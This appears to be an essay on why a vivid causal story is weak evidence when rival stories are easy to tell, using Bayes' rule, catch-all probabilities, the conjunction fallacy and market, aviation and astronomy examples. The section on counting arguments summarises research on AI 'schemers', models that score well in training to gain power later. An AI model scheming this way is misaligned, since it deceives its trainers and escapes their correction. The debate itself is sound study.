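# Why a vivid causal story is weak evidence when other stories are easy to tell

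## Causal stories, forecasts and evidence

A causal story links events in a chain of causes to explain something that happened or predict something that will. People rely on such stories in medicine, history, politics and investing, mostly without noticing. Hearing a story should hardly change anyone's estimate of what will happen if someone could have told an equally good story with a different ending, yet a good story still feels like a reason to believe its ending. Probability theory specifies how much a piece of evidence should count, and the psychology of explanation studies how much people let it count. The difference matters most for events with few precedents, where a detailed story may be most of what a forecaster has.

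Financial news produces examples almost daily. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report on the market close, gave three explanations. The Democrats had swept the midterm elections two days earlier, and investors feared that they would slow the construction of data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Interest rates had climbed since late summer, which made it harder for smaller firms that rent out AI computing, such as CoreWeave, to raise money. Investors also doubted that the enormous sums going into AI would earn a return.

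Other outlets offered more explanations for the fall. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* cited high valuations. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, pointed to voters who had rejected data centers that week. According to a Chinese news flash, 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026), Morgan Stanley's derivatives team calculated that leveraged funds, which borrow to multiply an index's daily moves and so have to sell after a fall, had $57 billion of US shares to sell that day. That was the most since records began in 2007, and explaining the fall by this selling requires no opinion on AI.

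Each of these explanations seems to account for the fall on its own. They could all be true, since a market can fall for several reasons at once, but how convincing each one sounds does not show how much it contributed. An earlier version of the closing report, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), was published while the market was still open and already gave all three explanations. By the close, CoreWeave's loss had shrunk from 12% to 10% and the chip maker AMD's had grown from 15% to 17%, but the explanations did not need to change.

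The day before, 4 November, the Dow Jones index rose 3% and the Nasdaq 1.4%. CBS News' *Dow posts biggest gain of the year* and AP's *US stocks rally toward their best day in 3 months* (2026) both attributed the rise to the election. The analyst Adam Crisafulli told investors that they were "happy to have the midterms out of the way". One day later, CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) attributed the fall to the election too, and quoted Crisafulli on the growing "headline" risks around AI. His two comments are consistent, because an election can remove uncertainty and also threaten data centers. But if the election can explain both a rise on Wednesday and a fall on Thursday, it could have explained almost any market move.

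A narrower version of the election story, in which the result hurt the builders of AI in particular, fits the evidence better. It would explain why shares tied to data centers had already dropped on the Wednesday while the wider market rose. But the same drop would also be expected if lenders were losing patience with those builders, or if their shares were too expensive. On the Thursday, Nebius, another firm that rents out AI computing, lost 15%, and Amazon and Alphabet lost 2.2% each. That pattern is evidence against a general panic about the economy, but it does much less to distinguish the stories about AI from one another.

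### Scenarios, forecasts and base rates

A rival story is another causal story that fits the same known facts, whether it leads to the same outcome or a different one. The financing story and the election story are rivals with the same outcome. "The election relieved investors" and "the election frightened investors" are rivals that start from the same event and lead to opposite outcomes. A story counts as easy to tell when someone could have explained a different outcome about as easily, with a story that sounded about as good. The loose form of the election story was easy to tell in this sense.

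A scenario is a detailed story about a possible future, written for planning or as a forecast. A probability forecast attaches a number to a definite event, usually with a date, such as a 60% chance that the Nasdaq will end the year below its close on 5 November. Anyone can later check whether the event happened and, over many such forecasts, whether events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Scenarios often contain numbers too, so the two are easy to confuse. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that around 30% of the expected additions to US data-center capacity in 2028 could be at risk from pauses in construction. The 30% is a share of the new capacity, and the wording "could be" doesn't specify how likely the pauses are.

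A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable past cases. Many analysts thought the size of the fall on 5 November pointed to more selling. The base rate for that claim is the share of earlier falls of similar size that were followed by further losses in the next few days. Counting them doesn't require a story, though deciding which past days are comparable takes some judgment.

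### What a story can do

A story can do three jobs, and people slide between them easily.

A causal story can show that something is possible. For example, some people may believe that no election could affect the plans of AI companies. Bruce Zaro, a wealth manager, gave Reuters an account of how one could. He said that many data centers still need permits, which will be hard to get because neighbors object to the strain on power and water. One coherent story is enough to show that an effect is possible, however many rival stories there are, provided that each step can really happen.

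A causal story can explain something already known, such as the Nasdaq's fall. The story is then meant to identify the causes, so rival stories matter because one of them may do so more accurately.

A causal story can also be offered as evidence that an unknown event is more probable than it seemed. The dispute over vivid stories concerns this third use. A story may work very well for the other two and be useless as evidence.

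Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied how people make decisions, gave an example of this in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). Late on 31 October 1979, a Western Airlines plane landed at Mexico City on a runway under construction and hit a truck. The cockpit transcript yields a story with five causes. The pilot had slept five hours out of the previous 24 and the navigator four. Smog hid the construction work. The radio failed two minutes before the landing. The control tower warned the crew that they were "to the left of the track", which could mean a slight drift or the wrong runway. With 43 seconds to go, a controller under stress mixed up the two runways.

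Dawes thought these five causes were well chosen but would together predict future crashes very badly. Crews are often tired, the weather is often bad, radios fail, and people in control towers sometimes shout the wrong thing. Investigators work backward from the crash and do not compare it with safe landings, whose recordings disappear unanalyzed.

### When an observation is evidence

A forecaster would need those missing recordings. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false, so knowing the first probability is not enough.

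Suppose the crew of tonight's flight is short of sleep, and that 60 of every 100 crews that crash were short of sleep (the figures are invented). If 60 of every 100 crews that land safely were short of sleep too, learning that tonight's crew is tired should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a crash. If the figure for safe landings were 20 in 100, tiredness would be evidence of a higher risk.

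The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as one number, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the example, it is 60 divided by 60, or 1, in the first case, and 60 divided by 20, or 3, in the second. A ratio of 1 means that the observation carries no information about the claim. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the observation should raise the claim's probability, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. The final estimate also depends on the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the evidence came in. Crashes are so rare that even a ratio of 3 leaves the crash very improbable.

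Suppose an investor hears a persuasive account of how AI shares will halve within a year. With so many analysts at work, somebody would very likely have told such a story whether or not the shares were going to halve. The ratio of the story's probabilities in the two cases is therefore close to 1, so hearing it is weak evidence that the shares will halve. A story may also contain facts that are evidence in their own right. For example, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. Such a record is less likely when lenders are calm, so it is some evidence of trouble at CoreWeave, with or without a story.

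Dawes had a second case, in which there was good reason to believe a causal story. Some engineers he knew objected to his treatment of the plane crash because they had used the same kind of backward analysis on artificial heart valves. Early valves had caused fatal blood clots in some patients, and the analysis suggested that the valve's shape was to blame. Dawes noticed that the engineers had then run experiments to see whether a new shape would work as they expected, a step they had not thought worth mentioning. A valve with a new shape should work better if the story about shape is right, and there is no particular reason for it to work better if the story is wrong. A successful experiment would therefore have a high likelihood ratio in favor of the story. The story itself was valuable because it suggested which experiment to run.

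### Why people reason with stories

Dawes explained the habit by describing humans as "the primates whose cognitive capacity shuts down in the absence of a story", at least when they have to combine probabilities. His best-known illustration concerns a hit-and-run accident in poor visibility, where the taxi might have been blue or green. If people learn that blue taxis cause 90% of the accidents in town because 90% of the taxis are blue, they tend to ignore the figure. If they learn that the figure is 90% because the blue company hires bad drivers and trains them poorly, they use it, even though the base rate and its bearing on the case are the same.

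An easily invented story can also lead people to misjudge a probability. Suppose that 80% of people dream in color and that people choose partners without regard to this trait. Both partners then dream in color in 64% of couples and neither does in 4%, so the partners are alike in 68%. When people are told the 68% figure and that one partner dreams in color, they put the chance that the other does too at 68%. The right answer is 80%. Dawes suspected that they make this mistake because the story that "like seeks like" comes to mind so easily.

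He admitted that he was oversimplifying. Most people will choose a medical treatment that works twice as often as another without knowing how it works. Other psychologists thought that the research on neglected base rates had exaggerated the problem. So his claim is better read as a strong tendency than as a law.

Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022) give a more favorable account of the same habit in *Conviction Narrative Theory*. Their theory concerns choices under what they call radical uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes or assign them probabilities. They argue that people then pick the narrative that feels right as an explanation, use it to imagine what would follow from an action, and act on how that imagined future makes them feel. A narrative in their sense may include analogies and a sense of what is good or bad, as well as a causal story. A widow who hears a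 noise at night might explain it by a burglar or a noisy cat, and the explanation she adopts will settle whether she goes downstairs with a baseball bat. On this view stories are a sensible tool, because people learn from the results of their actions and stories that lead to bad decisions tend to die out.

Part of the support for Johnson and colleagues' theory comes from interviews with 52 experienced money managers in 2007 and 2011, who repeatedly described their decisions as narratives. In 45% of the accounts of purchases from 2007, the manager described spotting something attractive through exceptional skill or effort. Each of those purchases also had a seller, who presumably had a story too. Johnson and colleagues grant that interviews cannot settle what goes on in people's heads, and they add experiments. In one, participants predicted more extreme future movements in a share price when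 they had read an explanation of its latest change, although in standard financial theory the reason for a past change has no bearing on future prices. In another, investors had grounds to think one government policy was 75% likely and another 25% likely. Their forecasts depended heavily on the effects of the more likely policy and not at all on those of the other, so they had adopted one story and treated it as certain. Johnson and colleagues count it as a limitation that people who have settled on a narrative are often blind to the alternatives.

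In *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022) answered 27 sets of commentators, who were deeply divided over whether radical uncertainty exists. Some treat every uncertainty as a matter of probabilities, however vague. Johnson and colleagues side with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. They do not conclude that all possibilities are equally plausible, and they say their theory has little to add where probabilities are known.

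If they are right, a story about the distant future has no precise likelihood ratio. One can still ask, without assigning numbers, whether an equally good story was available for the opposite ending. The theory's case for stories is that they help people reach a decision and stick to it, not that they show an ending is likely, since a story cannot raise a probability that cannot be assigned. A forecaster who says "70%" has assigned a probability, so the theory's case for trusting the story no longer applies.

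## Why a story that fits proves little when other stories fit too

The likelihood ratio that compares tired crews on crashed and safe flights can also be applied to stories. The evidence is then only that someone has come up with a good story for an outcome.

### What hearing a story should do to a forecast

Let E be the outcome, and let G be the fact that someone has produced a good story for E. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence changes a probability, gives

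P(E | G) = P(G | E) × P(E) / P(G)

where the bar means "given". The same rule holds for the outcome not happening, with "not E" written in place of E. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(G), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(E | G) / P(not E | G) = P(E) / P(not E) × a / b

Here a is the probability that a good story appears if E is coming, and b is the probability that one appears if E isn't. The odds on E after the story are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, a / b.

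Suppose an outcome has a prior probability of 10%, and a good story predicting it can be told in 90% of the cases where it happens and 80% of the cases where it doesn't (all these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 cases, the outcome happens in 100, and 90 of those come with a good story. It doesn't happen in the other 900, but 720 of those come with a good story too. The outcome therefore happens in 90 of the 810 cases with a good story, so hearing one raises its probability from 10% to only about 11%.

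If only b changes, to 0.1, the 100 cases that end in the outcome still supply 90 stories, but the other 900 supply only 90. The probability of the outcome after hearing the story is then 50%.

The story could be word for word the same in both examples. They differ in what people would have come up with if the outcome had not been going to happen, and the text of a story doesn't contain that information. Rereading the story or noticing how well its steps fit together therefore helps very little in deciding how far to believe its ending.

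A story is weak evidence when b is close to a, however much work it took to write. If a is 0.09 and b is 0.08, good stories for the outcome are rare and perhaps take an expert a year to write, but the ratio of a to b is the same as before, so the forecast still moves from 10% to 11%.

Failing to find a story is also evidence, and when stories are easy to tell, it should be more surprising than finding one. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.8, a good story is missing in 10% of the cases that end in the outcome and in 20% of the rest, so its absence halves the odds and lowers the forecast from 10% to about 5%.

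Hearing the same story from many people adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten easy-to-tell stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 even after allowing for the others, would together raise a probability of 10% to about 27%. But analysts read one another, and an analyst who repeats a colleague's story would usually have repeated it whether or not it was true. The second telling therefore has a ratio closer to 1 than the first.

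### Several explanations for one fact

When people explain something that has already happened, only the cause is uncertain. Commentators gave at least five explanations for the Nasdaq's fall on 5 November, counting all those about the election as one. Suppose that exactly one of the five was the main cause, that all were equally probable beforehand, and that each made a fall of that size equally probable. By Bayes' rule, each then has a probability of one in five.

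The five explanations share less than 100% of the probability, because the main cause may be something nobody mentioned. The catch-all is the probability kept for explanations or outcomes nobody has listed. If it is 30%, the five explanations split the remaining 70% equally, so each gets 14%. Each one fits the fall perfectly well but has an 86% chance of being wrong.

When there are many competing stories, even the most probable one can be improbable. If the interest-rate story were twice as probable as each of the other four, its probability would be about 23%. A commentator who backed it would have picked the most probable explanation and would still be wrong more than three times in four.

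A rival story can make an outcome more likely even as it makes the original story less likely, because both stories may lead to that outcome. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a firm renting out AI computing will fail because it cannot get permits for its data centers, and an 80% chance that it will survive because demand keeps growing. A colleague points out that lenders might pull out, which would also cause the firm to fail. The forecaster gives that story 20% and scales the others down in proportion. The permit story drops to 16%, but the chance that the firm fails rises from 20% to 36%.

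If the colleague had instead pointed out that a larger company might buy the firm and pay its debts, and she had given that story 20%, the permit story would also have dropped to 16%. The chance of failure would have dropped too, because the permit story is the only one listed that ends in failure.

Another way to reach the same outcome is a reason to doubt the original story but also a reason to expect the outcome. People often miss this and treat any rival story as evidence against the forecast. Which probability matters, the story's or the outcome's, depends on who is asking. A creditor of the firm cares whether it fails and should add up the probabilities of all the routes to failure. A politician who hopes to save it by speeding up permits needs the permit story in particular to be true.

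The forecaster had to lower the probability of the permit story only because she had reserved none for explanations she hadn't thought of. With a large enough catch-all, a new rival takes its probability from there. In the earlier example, five explanations have 14% each and the catch-all has 30%. If someone finds a sixth that is just as good, it takes 14 points from the catch-all, leaving 16%, and the first five don't change. A seventh leaves 2%. An eighth needs more than that, so the others have to shrink. Without a reserve, the five would have started at 20% each, and all of them would have had to shrink as soon as the sixth came up.

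Discovering a rival should therefore lower a story's probability only if the catch-all (the probability reserved for explanations not yet thought of) was too small, as it often is. If five minutes' thought turns up a new explanation as good as the old ones, there are probably more, and the catch-all should be larger.

In *Existential Risks*, a philosopher's survey of how humankind might end, Bostrom (2002) listed possible sudden disasters roughly in order of how probable he thought them. He put "something unforeseen" seventh, ahead of accidents in physics experiments. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and no formula gives the right position or probability for such a catch-all. The best guide is usually how often the true explanation was missing from the first list in similar cases.

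### Why the number of rival stories settles little

Splitting the 70% equally to get 14% worked only because the five explanations were assumed to be equally likely. Suppose a commentator splits the election story in two, one about the new Congress and one about the local votes against data centers. If each of the six explanations now gets an equal share of the 70%, the election's total rises from 14% to 23%, although nobody has learned anything about the market. The number of stories depends on how people divide up the possibilities, so a forecaster has to weigh each story by its own probability.

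The same problem arises in a dispute about AI. Companies train an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the results and making many small changes to the model's internal numbers that raise the score, usually with a method called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A finished model that scores very well may have the goals its trainers intended. Or it may have a quite different long-term goal and score well so as to get through training and gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a model a schemer. Both stories predict the high score, so the score has a likelihood ratio near 1, and which story is more likely to be true depends almost entirely on the prior.

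One way to set the prior is to count the kinds of model that would score well in training. In the argument Carlsmith lays out, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do this, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to score well. The argument concludes that there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the high scorers, so, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

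Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version. He points out that even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it. SGD may likewise favor one kind of model. Carlsmith also shows that such a preference could quickly outweigh a difference in numbers. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up, and each step of training could at least halve the number of possible goals. A hundred extra steps would cancel the numerical advantage of scheming goals, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

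He is moved, though, by a version he calls the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves real weight. He admits that this is unprincipled, and wonders whether he is just deferring to the people around him, who take the idea seriously. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model would be a schemer if it was somewhat better than humans, understood its own situation, and was trained with standard methods.

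Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody that uses the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. Many functions fit the training examples of a neural network, the kind of program in question, and far more of them do badly on new examples than do well. By that reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that has memorized its examples and learned nothing general. They worked this out for a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Networks trained this way do learn to add, even though the number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits and the proportion that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to compute.

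Training can also reach the bad networks. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones, and these are often close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one such comparison, SGD passed through a region full of bad solutions and ended at a solution that got 98.5% of new cases right.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. If they are divided into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument relies on the same rule, and they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

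Commenters on their post replied that nobody should count functions. Many settings of a network's internal numbers produce the same simple function, while few produce any particular complicated one. Counting settings instead therefore favors simple behavior, which tends to work on new examples, and the parody's absurd conclusion no longer follows. Another commenter asked what counting adds if the conclusion depends entirely on how the possibilities are weighted. Most guesses about the bias of a coin are wrong, but someone who has seen 600 heads in 1,000 flips can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

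The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a line drawn "at random" across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Picking the line's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, picking a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle gives 1/2, and picking the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4. "At random" has no meaning until someone specifies how the line is drawn, and the author thinks the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

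One commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any sensible way of dividing them up. The author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet clever animals usually have legs because evolution selected for them. The author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works.

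The parody defeats the raw count, which predicted with near certainty something that doesn't happen, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Without the counting argument, a forecaster is left with whatever prior she had, and a very low prior needs its own support. Belrose and Pope offer some. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on a subtle cue. That kind of evidence bears directly on the weights. Carlsmith arrives at 25% and Belrose and Pope at 0.1% mainly because they start from different priors once the counting argument is removed.

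### What philosophers say about the best available explanation

Philosophers call the step from "this explains the facts best" to "this is true" inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship in a terrible row but are then seen jogging together. Most people would conclude that they have made up, since that seems to be the best explanation. That conclusion looks much less safe if we learn that they used to be business partners and still have money matters to settle.

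In 1989 the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen objected that this inference lets people choose only among the explanations they have thought of. These may all be false, which would make the chosen one "the best of a bad lot". We can think it is probably true only if we already think the true explanation is probably on the list. If the catch-all, which covers every unlisted explanation, has a probability of 60%, no listed explanation can have more than 40%, however well it compares with the others.

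Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compared trusting the best available theory to expecting Jones to win the Olympics, knowing only that he is the fastest miler in Britain. He saw that a ranking isn't enough. A doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to cure the patient, not just that it is likelier to do so than any other drug.

Lipton nevertheless thought the objection failed. He argued that scientists can compare a theory with its denial, and since one of the two must be true, the comparison does more than rank theories that might all be false. Dellsén (2017), in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with a case in which someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary explains all of this, while "It was not a burglary" explains none of it. If the two compete as explanations,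 the burglary wins automatically, and so would any other story that explains the mess when compared with its own denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same weakness in adding "none of the above" to a list of explanations, since that entry rarely predicts anything.

A catch-all avoids this problem because it can have a probability without explaining anything. But we can't set that probability by comparing how good the stories are, so we have to base it on something else, such as how often earlier lists left out the true explanation.

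Lipton's other reply draws on that kind of record. Scientists rank new theories using theories they already accept. If their rankings are reliable, as van Fraassen's objection grants, those accepted theories must be mostly close to the truth. But scientists chose them in the same way, as the best available at the time, so the truth must often have been among the options. This is a fair point about a science with a long run of successes. But a forecaster predicting the effects of a new technology has hardly any accepted theories to rank with, and her rankings may not be reliable.

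Several philosophers have tried to repair inference to the best explanation by adding a condition. Lipton and others would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough." Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would require justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before anyone draws the conclusion, so the inference comes late in an inquiry. A forecaster can use Davey's condition more easily, because it requires her to look for rival explanations first.

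In his book on this form of inference, Lipton distinguished two senses of the "best" explanation. The likeliest is the one the evidence supports most, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. He thought that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, and that this is how people can infer anything from explanations. A vivid causal story is usually lovely, but there is dispute over how good a guide that is.

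There is some evidence that judging by explanatory quality misleads people. The sociologist Duncan Watts, in a passage reprinted as Farnam Street's *Whoever tells the best story wins*, describes an experiment in which people explained a set of invented medical symptoms. Most chose a single disease over a combination of two, even when the combination was twice as likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach found that explanatory quality moved people's probability estimates away from what Bayes' rule prescribes, but Douven later found that the participants who gave it more weight tended to be more accurate. Explanatory quality may well be a useful shortcut on familiar subjects, where people have learned what good explanations look like.

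The philosopher Kyle Stanford bases the worry about unlisted explanations on the history of science. According to Votsis's review of his 2006 book, Stanford claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Stanford infers that the same is true now. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes his argument as generalizing from every period and every field of science to the present and the future.

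*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) examines critics' reply that individual scientists may miss an alternative even when science as a whole does not. A large community searching for decades considers more alternatives than Darwin did alone. That is a reason to reserve less probability for explanations nobody has thought of when a question has been heavily studied than when a few people have recently written a scenario.

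A long search that finds no rival to a theory can count in the theory's favor. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked when this happens. If rivals exist, a serious search would probably find one, so finding none lowers the probability that they exist. But in a short article on the same argument, the authors warn that the gain may be tiny and that its size depends on the case. If nobody looked very hard, finding no rival was to be expected anyway.

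### Checking whether a story is cheap

The calculation depends on b, the probability that a good story would have appeared for an outcome that wasn't going to happen, and usually nobody has measured it. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld gave readers an intuitive sense of how large b can be.

Paul Lazarsfeld was reviewing *The American Soldier*, a study of US troops in the Second World War that drew on surveys of more than half a million men. Some people complained that such research only confirmed the obvious, so he listed what he presented as some of its findings, with short explanations. Educated men had more neurotic symptoms than uneducated men, because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street. Men from the country were in better spirits than men from the city, because they were used to hardship. Southerners coped better than northerners with the heat of the Pacific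 islands. Men were keener to go home while the fighting lasted than after Germany surrendered, because nobody wants to be killed.

Then he told his readers that the surveys had found the opposite of every one of these statements. The less educated men, for example, had more symptoms, and the southerners adapted to the heat no better than anyone else. He added that readers would have called the real results obvious too if he had given them first.

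Anyone can test a story by reversing the outcome and seeing whether someone who doesn't know what happened can explain the reversed version just as easily. If so, the story's fit is weak evidence that it is true. The result depends on what the storyteller knows. An army psychiatrist with the breakdown rates in her files could not have explained Lazarsfeld's false finding about education as easily as a layman could. A story that is easy for a layman to tell can be hard for an expert, who has to fit it to more facts. An expert's story can therefore deserve more weight, as long as those facts constrain it.

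The stories that reach a forecaster have also been selected for being entertaining. If people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, they will overrate the futures that make good entertainment, an error Bostrom called "good-story bias". He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Films in which heroes beat back an invasion of monsters sell more tickets, whichever outcome is more probable. He suggested giving somewhat more credence to the boring possibilities.

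A small example shows how strong such a filter can be. Suppose there are 100 equally probable futures, 20 dramatic and 80 dull, and that writers produce stories about nine in ten of the dramatic ones and one in ten of the dull ones. The public hears 18 dramatic stories and 8 dull ones. Someone judging by these stories would put the chance of a dramatic future at 69%, when it is 20%. Bostrom's version was conditional, since he didn't show that people's expectations come from fiction, and he called the research on risk perception messy. He also thought that correcting for the bias might raise rather than lower the estimate of total risk, because sudden extinction is one of the possibilities that make poor stories.

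Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a similar problem in statistics, the "garden of forking paths," in a 2013 paper. By convention, many researchers treat a result as real if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. That figure assumes that they would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken imagined a researcher who thinks that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a math problem depending on whether it is about healthcare or the military. If the effect shows up only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it shows up only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either explanation sounds like part of the original theory.

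If a researcher can look for an effect in ten independent places, each tested at the 5% level, chance alone produces at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. The problem can remain even if she runs only one analysis in good faith, because she may have chosen it after seeing the data, and other data would have led her to choose another. A commentator who explains the market after the close has the same problem, with many more possible explanations and no 5% threshold. Researchers deal with it by writing down their analysis before they see the data. A storyteller can do the same by stating beforehand which events the story would fail to explain.

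### What makes a story costly

A story is stronger evidence when it would have been hard to tell, or would have come out wrong, if the facts had been different. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes good explanations as hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling them. He gives the Greek myth of the seasons as an example of an explanation that is easy to vary. Hades carries off Persephone, who must return to the underworld for part of every year, and her mother Demeter grieves and brings on winter. Any other god with any other grievance would have explained winter equally well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm while Greece is cold, they could have added that Demeter drives the warmth to the other side of the world.

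The modern account is that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere leans toward the sun for half of the year. This means that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and that summer days are longer than winter days. If Australia had turned out to have winter in January, no small change would have saved this account, but the myth could have been made to fit either finding. In terms of likelihood ratios, the discovery that Australia has summer in January is therefore strong evidence for the tilt and no evidence for the myth.

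A story that is hard to vary can still be false. Being hard to vary means that facts could contradict it, and the forecaster still has to check whether they do. The clearest check is a risky prediction, one that would probably fail if the story were false. The engineers who redesigned heart valves made such a prediction, and a more famous one led to the discovery of Neptune. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The theory might have been wrong, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working separately, suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and Le Verrier calculated where it should be. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune on the first night, less than one degree from the predicted place.

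The planets all stay close to one circle around the sky. If Le Verrier's reasoning had been wrong and an undiscovered planet had happened to lie somewhere on that circle, the chance that it was within a degree of the spot he predicted would have been 2 in 360, or 1 in 180. Suppose that with correct reasoning he had only an even chance of being that accurate. The likelihood ratio is then 90, enough to raise a 10% prior that his reasoning was correct to about 91%.

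In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen body to explain an irregular orbit. Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and he suggested that another planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was circling closer to the sun. On paper this explanation was about as good as his earlier one, which had proved correct. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. Several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had conceived of in 1859, accounted for Mercury's motion without a new planet.

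## Why added detail makes a forecast seem more likely

Finding Neptune was strong evidence for Le Verrier's reasoning because his prediction was so specific. If he had predicted only that there was another planet somewhere beyond Uranus, he would have been more likely to be right, but finding one would have been weaker evidence. Each detail in a forecast is one more thing that can turn out wrong, so until someone has checked, a detailed forecast is less probable than a vaguer version, though many people judge it more probable.

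### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two things are both true. According to the conjunction rule, it can never be more probable than either of its parts. The proof takes one line:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≥ P(A and B)

The probability of A is the probability that A happens with B plus the probability that it happens without B, and neither can be less than zero. So "A and B" can't be more probable than A, however closely the two are connected. Even if B is the only possible cause of A, "A and B" is exactly as probable as A.

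The probability of a causal story is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a story describes how a refused building permit leads, in seven steps, to the bankruptcy of a firm that rents out AI computing. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the first two both happen with a probability of 64%, the first three with 51%, and all seven with 21%. The story still sounds likely because most people would call an 80% chance likely, and every step has one.

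The 21% applies only to this route. The firm could also go bankrupt in some other way, and a forecaster who splits a story into too many steps can make the product of their probabilities too small.

### Linda, and doctors' predictions

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether more than 3,000 people followed the rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

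Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. When they told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people who read the full description were judging how well each statement fitted it, and adding feminism improves the fit.

Knowing the subject didn't help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a given condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, was to have them. Shortness of breath is typical in patients with such a clot, and partial paralysis is very unusual. In problems like this one, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

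Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Of 32 doctoral students in decision science, 85% made the mistake about Linda when the two statements appeared in a list of eight. When 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated just the two statements, 36% made it.

### When the added detail is a cause

In the Linda problem, the added detail fits the description of a person. Tversky and Kahneman also wrote problems in which the added detail is a possible cause of the event, as it would be in a scenario. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about the coming year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were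 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. The flood estimate should have been higher, probably by a lot, because hurricanes and burst dams can also drown that many people.

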